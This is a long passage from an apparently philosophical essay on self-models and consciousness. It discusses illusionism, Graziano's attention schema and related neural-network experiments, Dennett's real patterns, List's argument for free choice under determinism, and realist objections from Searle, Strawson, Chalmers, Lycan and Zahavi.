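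Graziano argues that the model is of attention, and not of something else, by comparing it with the body schema's model of Bob's right arm. To test whether the body schema includes such a model, we ask Bob to close his eyes and describe his arm, then check the description against the real one. He gets the joint in the middle and the hand at the end right, doesn't mention the blood vessels, and usually knows when the arm is up. Similarly, attention can affect neurons, broadly resembles what people say about awareness, and nearly always changes when their reports of awareness change. For example, a driver who missed a road sign had almost certainly paid it no attention.

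Attention sometimes occurs without awareness in the laboratory, when people attend to something they say they didn't see. The theory allows for this because a model can fail to match what it represents, as when an amputee feels a missing limb. The theory also predicts that if awareness helps to control attention, attention should be harder to control without it. Graziano and Webb cite some studies that found this.

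Graziano has come to prefer the word "caricature" to "illusion". "Illusion" suggests to most people that the thing depicted doesn't exist, whereas a caricature distorts a real subject and may be useful because of the distortion. A photograph of a house that has been photocopied too many times is blurry, black and white, and three inches tall. Anyone who took it literally would look for a tiny flat house, but it still contains some information about the real one.

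He discusses the more extreme possibility that the model depicts nothing, which he calls hard illusionism, but he finds it unlikely that nearly every human brain would waste energy modeling something that doesn't exist. Frankish's view is easy to confuse with hard illusionism. Frankish denies that anything has phenomenal properties, but he holds that quasi-phenomenal properties are real and cause the reports, so his view also allows the model to depict something real.

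Graziano doesn't show that a sketchy model must be a false one. He often argues that the brain's models are all inaccurate because they are simplified, but a road map that leaves out hills doesn't represent the land as flat. Similarly, a model that leaves out the mechanism of attention needn't represent attention as having no mechanism. Someone who used it carefully could say, "I'm attending to the apple, and I have no idea how that works." Graziano and Webb need a further step, in which the brain treats the missing mechanism as absent and concludes that it has a non-physical essence. People do often reason like this. But if the error enters at that step, the attention schema itself may be accurate as far as it goes, and the false part is the conclusion people draw from it.

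### Agents that model their own attention

The claim that a model of attention helps to control attention can be tested by building an agent with such a model and then removing the model. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained a small neural network to play catch. A ball fell through a grid of 10 by 10 pixels while every other pixel flickered at random. The noise disappeared only inside a movable square of 3 by 3 pixels, the agent's "spotlight" of attention. At each of ten time steps, the agent gained half a point if the spotlight covered the ball and lost half a point if it didn't. It gained two points for catching the ball with a paddle and lost two for missing.

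The attention schema was a second grid that showed where the spotlight was. With it, the agent learned to follow the ball and catch it. When the researchers switched the schema off after training, performance fell sharply, and an agent that never had one learned poorly. In theory, the agent received enough information to learn the game with or without the schema. This is good evidence that a model of attention can be useful, but it isn't evidence that misdescribing attention is useful. The second grid left out almost everything about attention, but it always showed the spotlight's position correctly.

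Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing an imperfect model in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema in controlling visuospatial attention*. They replaced the exact copy with a black square that the agent could move freely, and gave it no instructions about what to do with the square. In their version, an agent could earn at most 4 points for tracking the ball and 2 for catching it. With half the pixels flickering, the trained agent averaged 3.74 and 1.73. When the researchers moved the square at random, the agent averaged 0.93 and −0.03.

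The agent had learned to use the square to keep track of its attention. A separate network could predict the spotlight's position 60 per cent of the time from the agent's view of the game alone, and 81 per cent of the time when it was also given the square. Chance was 1.6 per cent. But the square didn't simply follow the spotlight, and the same position of the square could go with several positions of the spotlight. An agent with an exact copy of the spotlight did no better, averaging 3.73 and 1.77, so in this game a rough indication worked as well as an accurate one.

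The hint also helped most at moderate noise levels. When all the pixels outside the spotlight were black, the agent could see where its spotlight was and barely needed the square. This supports the idea that a self-model only has to supply information that the rest of the system can't get more easily another way, though the researchers trained just one agent at each noise level.

Other experiments looked at cooperation. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that networks coordinated better on visual tasks when they had learned to predict their own attention. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) adapted that design, using the kind of attention found in transformers, the networks behind modern chatbots. The researchers trained networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as golf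 balls and garbage trucks, and trained some of them to predict their own attention as well. They then recorded the attention patterns of one network, the sender, and scrambled half of them. A second network, the receiver, had to learn which patterns were genuine, a task on which guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% correct | 70.6% correct |
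| Sender without schema | 54.6% correct | 52.8% correct |

Having a schema made a network somewhat better at judging others and much easier for others to judge. It made no detectable difference to how well the networks sorted pictures, either at first or after retraining on new categories, so the schema wasn't just making them better at everything. Farrell and colleagues connect this result with work by Premakumar and colleagues, whose networks became simpler and more regular when they had to predict their own internal activity.

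In a further test, two networks coloured in the same picture. They shared a reward for each newly coloured pixel and a heavy penalty when both chose the same one. For example, 100 new pixels were worth 50 points with no overlap but about 18.5 with a single overlapping pixel. The average reward was 2.04 for pairs in which both networks had a schema, 1.91 for mixed pairs, and 1.76 for pairs with no schema. Overlap fell less, from about 57.8 pixels to 54.5. In mixed pairs, the network without a schema gradually coloured more while its partner kept to small areas. Farrell and colleagues take this as a sign that the partner had become predictable, though a partner that colours very little is also easier to avoid.

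The comparison between the two kinds of network is imperfect because only the networks with a schema had extra layers that set some of their attention scores to zero. These layers made the attention patterns sparser, which may have made the scrambled ones easier to spot whether or not the network could predict itself.

None of these agents claimed to be aware of anything. The experiments support Graziano's explanation of why a brain would model its attention, but they don't test his claim that such a model leads its owner to believe in an inner awareness, let alone his claim that this belief is false. Testing this would require a system that describes its own awareness, and evidence that the description comes from its attention schema.

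### A model that nobody recognises as one

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger attributes more error to the self-model than Graziano does. In *Being No One* (2003), he argued that nobody has ever been or had a self. On his account, some organisms have self-models but can't recognise them as models, so they take themselves to be the selves that the models portray.

Metzinger calls this property of a model transparency. In *What's the Use of Consciousness?*, Frith and Metzinger define a transparent state as one that we experience directly as reality, not as a representation of it. It is like a clean window, through which you see the garden and not the glass. In McDermott's terms, the owner has only normal access to most of her self-model, and she can't step back from it as his robot did from its reading of the bent stick.

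Frith and Metzinger use regret to show how much such a model can contain. A man who regrets a cruel remark has a self-model in which he could have stayed silent even if everything leading up to the remark had been exactly the same. The model also represents him as the same entity that made the remark and will have to live with it. Frith and Metzinger call this sameness over time a fiction. The fiction is useful because people who expect to feel regret choose differently, and the prospect makes them take their group's norms into account.

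This is the most sweeping of the four versions, because it makes the owner part of the misdescription. But transparency alone can't establish that, because my experience of the garden is transparent too, and the garden exists. Transparency explains why an error in the self-model would be so hard to notice, but Metzinger needs a separate argument that there is one. He argues that nothing in the organism corresponds to the lasting inner owner that the model portrays. Dennett, who thought of the self as a useful abstraction like a centre of gravity, would have agreed that no such object exists, but would not have concluded that talk about selves is false.

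### Judging the concepts one at a time

All four versions tend towards a single verdict on everything they cover. The AI and neuroscience researcher Steven Byrnes instead assesses the self-model concept by concept, in a series of essays from 2024 that he revised in 2026. He starts from the idea that the brain, by learning to predict what will happen next, builds models of its own activity as well as of things like trucks and birds. He then asks whether each concept is "veridical", meaning that something in the brain's workings corresponds to it, regardless of who is looking.

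Byrnes thinks the concept of awareness is fairly accurate. It represents something real about the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which deals with thoughts more or less one after another, although the concept gets parts of this wrong. He uses "the Active Self" for the inner something that people credit with their deliberate actions. In his essay *The Active Self*, he concludes that this concept, unlike awareness, corresponds to nothing at all.

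Byrnes's explanation starts with surprise. A rock in your hand soon stops surprising you, and you stop paying attention to the flicker on an untuned television even though it is unpredictable. A live mouse holds your attention and keeps surprising you. He argues that people treat this surprise as a property of the mouse, much as they treat funniness as a property of a joke, and come to see the mouse as containing a kind of life force that makes it act. A small child then notices something similar in her own mind. An appealing idea sets off planning, and she can't foresee the plan, though she can roughly predict its result. She naturally concludes that something in her mind wants things and makes them happen.

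The planning and the surprise are both real, but the surprise reflects the limits of the child's predictions, not a force inside her. Byrnes adds that not everyone's self-model has an Active Self. Some people have several, and some long-term meditators report that theirs has gone. This variation shows that a brain can work without the concept, but it doesn't show that the concept is false, since people can also disagree about things that exist.

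The stronger reason for Byrnes's verdict is how he defines the Active Self. It has to be inherently unpredictable and uncaused, and no part of a brain is like that. If the term meant only the planning that follows when someone likes the thought of herself doing something, the Active Self would exist, and Byrnes describes that planning in some detail. He says he is denying only the uncaused source of action, not everything people mean by "self".

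### The dispute with McDermott

An illusionist and McDermott could examine McDermott's robot as it looks at the green house and agree about every part, including why it can't stop believing in a shared greenness. They would expect to find something similar in people, and wouldn't expect an engineer to find a simple greenness anywhere in the machinery.

McDermott and Frankish disagree about which property the robot attributes to itself when it says it has a sensation of green. McDermott holds that having the sensation consists in representing the house as unanalysably like other green things, so the robot is right. Frankish holds that the robot attributes a phenomenal property to one of its states, and since no state has such a property, the robot is wrong. More facts about the robot won't settle the disagreement, because they already agree on the facts about it.

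McDermott and Frankish differ on how much error the concept of a sensation can survive. Scientists once thought that atoms were indivisible. When they learned to split them, they gave up that belief but kept the word. But when people stopped believing in magic powers, they concluded that there had never been any witches, even though the women accused of witchcraft were real. McDermott treats sensations like atoms, and Frankish treats them like witches. This difference explains why O'Brien and Akman could read McDermott as denying qualia while he insisted that he wasn't.

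Graziano's caricature falls between the two. If "awareness" means whatever process leads people to talk about it, Bob is aware of the apple but wrong about some of what his awareness is like. If it means an essence with no mechanism, he has never been aware of anything. Graziano declines to say which part of his theory is consciousness, and compares the question to asking which part of a car contains its "drive-around essence".

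The choice of words makes less practical difference than one might expect, because neither McDermott nor Frankish thinks that a robot with the right self-model lacks anything that people have. McDermott would say that both the robot and people have sensations, and Frankish would say that both are under an illusion.

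## The view that the self-model is literally true of higher-level facts

On the third view of the self-model, "I chose the coffee" and "I see red" are true in the same ordinary way as a statement about which computer folder a letter is in. They describe higher-level facts, so nobody should expect to find a choice or redness by inspecting single neurons. If this view is right, the self-model contains no error here, and McDermott's relaxed standard of accuracy and Frankish's explanation of how an illusion arises are unnecessary.

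The view needs a test that separates true higher-level descriptions from empty ones, though, because calling a description "higher-level" doesn't make it true. An astrologer could also claim to describe higher-level facts about your week.

### When a pattern is real

The best-known test comes from Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). Dennett rejected qualia but defended beliefs, which he compared to centres of gravity. *Real Patterns* uses pictures made of dots to answer critics of this comparison, some of whom thought centres of gravity were obviously fictions while others thought they were obviously real.

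Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots. The program that printed them made ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, which produces five black squares. Random noise then altered some of the dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are out of place, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. Ten bits can identify any one of the 900 dots, so the list takes 90 bits, and the rule adds only a few more. The noisiest picture has so many exceptions that using the rule saves nothing. By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. A person who has found such a pattern can also bet on the next dot, allow for noise in the odds, and win more than they lose.

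His next example is the Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell will be off. This rule determines everything that happens, and it contains nothing about moving objects. Yet a five-cell pattern called a glider reappears one square further along the diagonal every four ticks. If nothing gets in its way, it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal after 400 ticks, and you can work this out without tracking individual cells.

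In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and similar objects. Someone who knew what it was could predict its next move by looking for a good one, which is far quicker than following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Dennett thinks people predict one another in much the same way. If you throw a brick at a man, you can predict that he will duck without tracing the light from the brick to his eye, because you know he can see it coming and doesn't want to get hurt.

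Dennett also held that patterns like these have causal powers. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws people in because of what they take it to mean. Changing the sign's meaning would change the crowd's size more than changing the colour of its lettering would.

By this test, much of what people say about themselves is literally true. "I want to leave the party" is a short description that lets us predict that the speaker will look for his coat and refuse another drink. It can be true even if no separate item in his brain matches the words.

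On this view, however, a self-description may be less definitely true than the speaker supposes. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones have different accounts of what Ella believes and wants. Both accounts are compact and predict her behaviour well, but they disagree about some cases, such as whether she will order the steak or the lobster, and each man treats his failed predictions as noise. Dennett thought there might be no further fact that made one account right. If so, Ella's own account could be true of one real pattern in her behaviour and conflict with another equally real one.

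### Virtual machines

The self-model represents its owner's wishes and sensations as causes, whereas a pattern can sound like something an observer picks out. Computers provide a clearer case of higher-level causes. A virtual machine, in the sense used here, is one that exists because a program is running, as a spreadsheet does. Suppose a spreadsheet turns a total red when spending goes over budget. The high total caused the change, because a total within budget would have stayed black. But no single part of the hardware is the total. The operating system may move the number around in memory while the program runs, and the same spreadsheet could run on quite different circuits. An engineer who traced every voltage could explain the change without adding the total as a further cause, because on any one occasion the total consists of those voltages.

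Sloman and Chrisley, in *Virtual machines and consciousness* (2003), apply this idea to minds. They start from the hypothesis that "consciousness" has no well-defined meaning but refers to various features of how people and animals process information. Designing virtual machines with some of these features should help show what the features are. On this account, a mind is a network of many virtual processes that run concurrently at different speeds and affect one another.

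In a later paper, *Functionalism, revisionism, and qualia* (2016), Chrisley and Sloman describe where qualia would fit in. Some systems can examine intermediate results of their own perception and can tell changes in the world from changes in themselves, as you can when you tap your lower eyelid and the scene seems to jump. Other intermediate results never reach the processes that could report them, or the system overwrites them before it can report them. Chrisley and Sloman propose that qualia are properties of the virtual-machine states that give rise to thoughts and talk about qualia.

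This makes it true that people have sensations of red, but they can still be wrong about what those sensations are like. They may take them to be private, impossible to describe and independent of everything else in the system. Chrisley and Sloman say this is a mistake, which they still have to explain. They compare it to an ordinary illusion, in which a real object looks different from how it is. They think Frankish's position would be better named after hallucination, where there is no object at all. They group McDermott's view with their own, and report that he explicitly adopted their account in 2007.

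An opponent can object that Chrisley and Sloman have changed the subject, because "qualia" simply means private, indescribable qualities. They reply that the ancients had a mistaken theory of gold but were still talking about gold. A word can refer to whatever causes and regulates its use, even if its users describe that thing badly. This reply needs a limit, because crop failures helped to cause talk about witches and nobody concludes that witches were crop failures. Chrisley and Sloman have a better case because a virtual-machine state that carries information about colour does much of what people expect a sensation of red to do, while a crop failure does nothing people expected of a witch. McDermott and Frankish already disagree about whether that is enough to make the state a sensation.

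### List's argument about free choice

The philosopher Christian List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, argues that an agent could have real alternatives even if physics is deterministic. He accepts that a free agent must have more than one action open to her. He doesn't weaken this to the claim that she would have acted differently if she had tried, because a man whose obsession stops him from ever trying anything else could pass that test.

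For example, Ana is at a café counter, about to order. The physical state of the world is either a1 or a2, which differ only in the positions of a few molecules in her brain. A theory of human action treats both as the same agent-state, A, because Ana has the same beliefs, wishes and surroundings in each. Under the laws of physics, a1 leads to a state in which she orders tea (agent-state B), and a2 leads to a state in which she orders coffee (agent-state C).

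| Physical history | The same history at the agent's level |
|---|---|
| a1, then tea | A, then B |
| a2, then coffee | A, then C |

List calls a level deterministic if any two of its possible histories that agree up to some time also agree from then on. The physical level is deterministic because its histories differ from the start, but the agent's level is not, because its histories agree at A and then diverge. An action is possible for Ana at a given time if she performs it in some agent-level history that matches her actual one up to that time. Ordering tea and ordering coffee are therefore both possible for her, although the physical facts determine which she will order.

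Grouping states doesn't guarantee this result. If a2 also led to tea, only B could follow A, and Ana would have no alternative at either level. On List's view, then, whether people have alternatives is a factual question. He says he would have to give up the view if psychologists arrived at a truly deterministic theory of human action.

So far, this shows only that the two levels are consistent. To argue that the agent's level is the right one for questions about choice, List relies on the principle that the best guide to what exists in any domain is the best scientific theory of that domain. He thinks the best theories of human action are advanced versions of decision theory, which represent people as having several options. Adding or removing an option can change what these theories predict, even if the agent wouldn't have chosen that option.

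### Is the openness only ignorance?

Anyone who knew that the physical state was a1 would know that Ana was about to order tea. This may seem to show that coffee was possible only in the sense that someone who didn't know the physical state couldn't rule it out.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because opening the box reveals what was in it all along, while learning that the state is a1 doesn't change which states count as A or the fact that some of them lead to coffee. List also anticipates the objection that he has defined free will into existence. He replies that beliefs and desires are missing from physics too, and few people doubt that they are real for that reason.

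But a fact that holds regardless of what anyone knows can still leave out something important. Suppose a1 and a2 are equally common. Coffee then follows A half the time, but it never follows a1, the state Ana was in. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a probabilistic model from assumptions he thinks List is committed to. In this model, physical determinism rules out alternatives for the agent. *Compatibilist libertarianism* uses the atomic slit case to argue that physical details affect what an agent can do.

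According to *No easy compatibilism*, philosophers who try to reconcile determinism with the ability to do otherwise usually deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws of nature are, which many others find unacceptable. The café example shows how List appears to avoid either denial. For Ana to order coffee under the same laws, the state beforehand would have to have been a2. Her agent-level past would have been the same, but the physical past would have been different. So whether she could have ordered coffee depends on which of the two pasts we must hold fixed. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, accept that List's model is consistent but deny that it establishes a satisfactory reconciliation. They seem right about the model alone. It allows us to hold only the agent-level past fixed, but the reason to do so has to come from List's argument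 about the best theories of action.

### True, but less than the self-model claims

The regretful man described by Frith and Metzinger believes he could have kept quiet even if everything leading up to his cruel remark had been exactly the same. On List's account, this belief can be true if "everything" covers the man's beliefs, wishes and surroundings, but not if it also covers every molecule.

The "everything" in the man's self-model could include molecules even if the model doesn't represent them, because people often mean more than they could list. If a shopkeeper says that everything in her warehouse burned, she is also talking about boxes she has forgotten, and she is wrong if one of them survived.

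List's own reply uses the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "can", on which the word always means "can, in view of" something. You may be able to fly to Paris in view of the timetable, but not in view of your bank balance. A judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise means in view of the man's capacities, not the history of every particle. Peck, in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, argues that List's possibilities are still hypothetical, which List wanted to avoid. Bondi Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, resists the common assumption that such context-dependent possibilities are second-rate, though he finds List's agent-level version questionable.

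Having alternatives is also not enough for control. List notes that his model can show how chance arises in a deterministic world, so a tossed coin could have open alternatives in much the same sense as Ana does, yet nobody thinks the coin chooses. He answers by distinguishing what is possible for an agent from what is rational for her. Martin Luther could have withdrawn his criticism of the Church, but only standing by it fitted his convictions, so his choice was not random. List concedes that agents often can't both do otherwise and fully endorse what they do. This distinguishes Luther from a coin, although some people may think "it was up to me" requires more.

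The view achieves less for sensations. Frankish already agrees that people see red, if this means that they detect the colour and respond to it, so showing that "I see red" is true in this sense doesn't settle any disagreement with him. If the sentence also ascribes an intrinsic, private quality to the experience, Chrisley and Sloman reject that part, as Frankish does.

### Choosing the level afterwards

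If a claim is false at one level, its defender can look for another level at which it is true, and with enough freedom in defining levels, can always find one. Suppose you record the temperature of a stone at eight moments as it warms in the sun. You can pair these temperatures, in order, with the first eight moves of a chess game, then claim that at a higher level the stone was playing chess. You could defend any self-model in the same way, however wrong, by grouping its owner's brain states to match whatever he said about himself.

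The trick can't give you the ninth move, because you copied the first eight from the game and learned none of them from the stone. Dennett considers a similar trick, in which you give each of his dot pictures a one-letter name and call the letter a very short description. Naming every possible picture of 900 dots would require 2⁹⁰⁰ names, and picking one out would take 900 bits, so the names would save no space.

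Millhouse (2021) proposes a criterion for the interpretation itself. If a physical system really has a given pattern, a short program should be able to compute the interpretation. A program that interpreted the stone as playing chess would have to contain the list of pairings, so it would get longer with every move.

Another safeguard is to fix the grouping first and then use it to predict cases that played no part in choosing it. Astrologers have an elaborate system of patterns, but Dennett observes that people have made money only by selling these patterns, never by betting on them. By contrast, people successfully predict new behaviour every day by ascribing beliefs and wishes. List's reliance on the best theories of action is a similar safeguard, provided that researchers choose those theories for how well they explain behaviour and not to rescue free will. The claim that red has an intrinsic,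 private quality does worse, because it adds nothing to what we could already predict from which colours a person confuses or calls alike.

Independent prediction rules out the chess-playing stone, but it may not single out one level. McAllister points out that data exhibit many patterns, which raises the question of how to tell which are evidence of a real phenomenon. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* mentions a technique for building the smallest model that predicts a signal as well as any pattern in it allows, though there was no proof that only one such model exists.

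The level that predicts best may not be the one List wants. Someone who could distinguish a1 from a2 would predict Ana's order better than someone who knew only that she was in A. Dennett would answer that a simple pattern with some errors may be more useful than an accurate one that takes too much work to calculate. This is a good answer for beliefs, but for free choice it partly revives the complaint about ignorance, because the right level now depends on what the predictor has the resources to measure. List could still say that even a predictor with unlimited resources would need A to explain what Ana has in common with other undecided customers, whose molecules are nothing like hers.

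## The view that experience is not a product of self-modelling

McDermott, Frankish, and Chrisley and Sloman disagree about whether "I see red" is true, but they all explain why someone says it by describing what the speaker's brain represents and computes. Realists about experience think this explanation leaves out the experience. On their view, a stubbed toe hurts whether or not any self-model describes the pain. A self-model can describe the pain accurately or inaccurately, but doesn't produce it.

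Realists won't concede that there might be no experience at all, but they can accept that people choose less freely than they suppose, that the self is less unified than it appears, and that people often misjudge the details of their own experience. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, gives the example of the visual field, which seems detailed all the way across but isn't. Realists also don't have to believe in anything non-physical. The materialist philosopher Galen Strawson (2016), in *Consciousness Isn't a Mystery. It's Matter*, writes that we know exactly what consciousness is, because it is experience of any kind.

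### A pain that seems to be felt

John Searle argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that experience is an exception to the way science usually corrects appearances. Physicists discovered that the heat of a gas is the motion of its molecules. They could set aside how heat feels to a hand, because the feeling wasn't what they were studying. Someone who studies pain can't set aside how it feels, since the feeling is the subject. Searle and Strawson both conclude that, for experience, the appearance is the reality. As an argument against illusionism, this becomes:

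1. If someone seems to feel a pain, he feels one.
2. People sometimes seem to feel pains.
3. So people sometimes feel pains.

A person can still be wrong about which experience he is having. Suppose someone tells a blindfolded student to expect a hot iron and then presses an ice cube against his neck. For a second, the student may be sure that he feels burning. This case doesn't refute the argument, because the student felt something, even if it was only cold and fright.

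The best reply is that the argument needs "seem" to mean the same thing in both premises, and an illusionist will reject one of them on either meaning. If "he seems to feel a pain" describes how things feel to him, the first premise is trivially true, but an illusionist will deny that anyone ever seems to feel a pain in that sense. If it means that his brain represents him as feeling a pain, an illusionist will agree that this happens all the time but deny that it guarantees a pain, since brains represent plenty of things that aren't there.

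The realist still strongly feels that one meaning can't apply here without the other. I can easily imagine being wrong about whether there is a tomato in front of me, but it is much harder to imagine judging, sincerely and attentively, that I have a bad headache when nothing hurts.

### Who has the illusion?

Strawson makes a related point in *The Consciousness Deniers*, a 2018 essay in The New York Review of Books. He asks you to suppose that someone has hypnotised you into feeling intense pain. A bystander may call the pain illusory because nothing has injured you, but it hurts all the same. Strawson holds that any illusion of experience is already a case of experience:

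1. If consciousness is an illusion, somebody has the illusion.
2. To have an illusion is to have an experience.
3. So if consciousness is an illusion, somebody is conscious.

Chalmers rejects illusionism but doesn't think this argument refutes it. He points out that an illusion can be just a false judgment. If you keep your eyes on one word in a newspaper, you can't read another word a few inches away, although the whole page seemed sharp a moment ago. You wrongly judged that you had a detailed experience of the whole page. According to Chalmers, this false judgment doesn't need an experience of its own. An illusionist can say the same about every experience we think we have.

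The newspaper example doesn't quite support the illusionist's case, because the reader misjudges one experience while having many others. It doesn't show that a creature with no experience at all could have illusions. But false representations in general don't require experience. The faulty computer that always displays "file deleted" is often wrong, and nobody supposes that it feels anything when it is. The realist has to show that the illusion of consciousness, unlike the computer's error, must be felt. Strawson's hypnosis case can't show this, because an illusionist will treat hypnotic pain the same way as ordinary pain.

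A 2019 paper on *establishing illusionism* argues that Chalmers concedes too much. It finds a flaw, the "pre-illusion problem", in how illusionists set up their view, and concludes that neither the existing defence of illusionism nor two further strategies can remove it.

The word "somebody" raises a separate difficulty because it suggests a spectator inside the head. McDermott answers that experience belongs to the whole system, just as a cell is alive although none of its parts are. The person can then have the illusion without a smaller person inside who also has it.

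In a reply to Strawson that Olivier5 quotes on an online philosophy forum, Dennett says that he denies only the kind of experience Strawson insists on. Many people who reflect on consciousness think it acquaints them directly with qualia, and Dennett calls this "a philosopher's illusion". An illusion of this kind is a mistaken theory, which a person can hold without having any special feeling. But a child with earache has no theory of acquaintance, and the realist is asking whether the earache hurts. In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett objected that Strawson misrepresented him as implying that no one has ever really suffered.

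### Why red looks like this

The philosopher Joseph Levine introduced the term "explanatory gap" in 1983. In a later passage that McDermott quotes, Levine says that physicalists must do more than describe the physical side of a mental state. They must explain why someone in that state has the particular experience he does. The motion of molecules explains why a heated gas expands and why a hot pan burns a hand. Damage signals in the nerves similarly explain why the hand pulls away, but they don't seem to explain why the burn feels as it does. A theory of self-models faces the same difficulty:

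1. A complete account of a person's self-model would explain why he believes that red looks like this.
2. Explaining why someone believes something is different from explaining the thing he believes.
3. So a complete account of his self-model would not explain why red looks like this.

Explaining a belief usually doesn't explain what the belief is about. A history of how astronomers came to believe in Neptune doesn't explain how Neptune formed. But the tooth fairy doesn't exist, so once you have explained why children believe in her, there is nothing left to explain. McDermott thinks the same is true of our belief that there is a fact about how red looks. The argument that something remains unexplained assumes that there is such a fact, so it can't be used to prove it.

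Chalmers argues that correcting people's beliefs about their experience hardly narrows the gap, because the hard problem never depended on those beliefs. Even if Chrisley and Sloman are right that experience isn't private, simple or non-physical, and felt redness is a complicated physical property that other people could in principle detect, one can still ask why having it is like anything. Chalmers therefore thinks only the full-strength illusionism that Frankish defends could make the problem disappear, and he has written that he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist.

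A materialist can instead accept the gap and explain why we should expect it. Lycan, in another passage that McDermott quotes, says that a person refers to his own sensation with an inner "mental word" that works differently from any English expression for the same brain state. Nobody else can use that word for his state, so nobody can explain to him in public language why the state feels like *that*. Lycan thinks the missing explanation almost counts in materialism's favour. Similarly, a map can show every part of a park and still not show a visitor where she is until someone adds a "you are here" arrow.

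The comparison supports the claim that one fact can look like two when people think of it in different ways. But it doesn't remove the puzzlement. The visitor has nothing left to ask about her location once she sees the arrow, whereas someone who learns which brain process occurs when he sees red usually still wonders why red should look like anything. Levine himself concluded in 1983 that the gap didn't show materialism to be false. The gap is a reason to think that the self-model theory is incomplete, but not that sensations are something other than brain processes.

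### Whether monitoring can create a quality

Lycan's objection combines McDermott's claim that qualia arise only through self-modelling with a principle about monitoring:

1. A perceptual state that nothing monitors has no felt quality.
2. Monitoring a state only makes its owner aware of qualities that the state already has.
3. So monitoring a perceptual state can't give it a felt quality.

Lycan thinks the conclusion follows from McDermott's starting point. But he also thinks people do have qualia, so he infers that perceptual states must have had felt qualities all along. McDermott "emphatically" rejects the principle about monitoring.

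The principle is true in many cases. A thermometer doesn't heat the boiler it measures, and a security camera doesn't cause the theft it records. But some things depend on how people or machines represent them. A singer is famous because many people know about her, and McDermott's computer file exists partly because an entry describes it.

Lycan's principle is therefore too general, but the examples that refute it don't settle whether felt redness is like the file or like Godzilla.

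Lycan and McDermott should disagree about a driver who stops at a red light while thinking about dinner and never notices the light. On Lycan's account, the driver's perception could have had its red quality even though he wasn't aware of it. McDermott's account implies that the driver had no sensation, because the perception never reached his self-model. Asking the driver wouldn't help, because he would have to monitor what he sees in order to answer, and the disagreement is about what happens when he isn't monitoring it.

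Two realist arguments are also in tension in this case. If an experience is how things appear to someone, as Searle holds, a red quality that appears to nobody can't exist. A realist who also wants to use Lycan's objection can still say that any pain that seems to be felt is felt, but must allow that some felt qualities occur without seeming to anyone to occur.

### Self-awareness before self-models

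Phenomenologists, who study experience from the first-person point of view, raise a different objection to self-model theories. One of them, Dan Zahavi, argues in *Subjectivity and Selfhood* (2005) that every experience comes with a minimal awareness of it as one's own. When I taste coffee, I don't first notice a taste and then work out whose it is. Zahavi calls this awareness pre-reflective, meaning that I have it before I think about myself. If he is right, a self-model can add to self-awareness but can't be its source.

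The argument for this view starts from cases of recognising oneself. A woman looks at a shop's security screen and sees a shopper whose bag is hanging open. She feels sorry for the shopper until she moves her arm, sees the figure do the same, and realises that she is looking at herself. To realise this, she had to know already that she was the one who moved her arm. If she knew that only by matching another picture to herself, she would need further self-knowledge to make that match, and so on without end. So at least some self-awareness can't consist in recognising oneself in a picture or a model.

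This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that people look at their self-models and recognise the person portrayed, but McDermott's theory doesn't require that. His robot has a symbol for itself, and its predictions about that symbol guide its own motors. When it plans for whatever the symbol stands for to roll left, the robot itself rolls left. Because the wiring connects the model to its owner, the robot never has to work out which robot the model portrays, and the regress stops without requiring any prior experience.

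Zahavi can reply that wiring explains how the robot uses the symbol but not why an experience feels like mine. If every experience does have that feeling, he is right that the theory leaves it out. The evidence that every experience has it comes mostly from careful descriptions of experience, which vary. Some people with schizophrenia report that some of the thoughts in their minds belong to someone else. Zahavi answers that they still experience these thoughts from the inside, or the thoughts wouldn't trouble them as they do. That is plausible, but it reduces the feeling of "mineness" to little more than the fact that someone has the experience. A theory that explained the experience might then have nothing more to explain about its owner.

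### Explaining why people say they are conscious

The realists have argued from experience to what a theory of the mind must include. Chalmers also considers starting from what people say. People say that they are conscious, and many also say things like "I can't see how consciousness could be physical". He calls explaining this second kind of remark the meta-problem of consciousness. It includes explaining the intuitions that science will always leave something out and that another person might see green where I see red.

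Saying something is behaviour, and scientists know in principle how to explain behaviour by finding a mechanism that produces it. The meta-problem is therefore what Chalmers calls an easy problem, though nobody has solved it. McDermott's colour robot and Graziano's attention schema are partial attempts at a solution. In 1987, Chalmers argued that almost any intelligent machine would call itself conscious and be puzzled about it, and at the time he took this as a reason to attribute consciousness to machines.

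A solution might instead be a reason to doubt it in people. Georges Rey, another philosopher whom McDermott quotes, imagines a machine that prints out that no theory or instrument could ever give it reason to think it isn't conscious. Suppose engineers can explain every word of this from the machine's program, without mentioning experience. If scientists could one day do the same for us, it is unclear why our own insistence should count for more. Chalmers sets out the worry as what philosophers call a debunking argument:

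1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs aren't justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness aren't justified.

People use arguments of this form against belief in gods, and they have some force. If a fuel gauge is stuck at half, a driver who trusts it may be right, but he has no good reason to think the tank is half full. The conclusion is weaker than illusionism, since an unjustified belief can be true. But someone who accepts the conclusion has lost his main reason for resisting illusionism.

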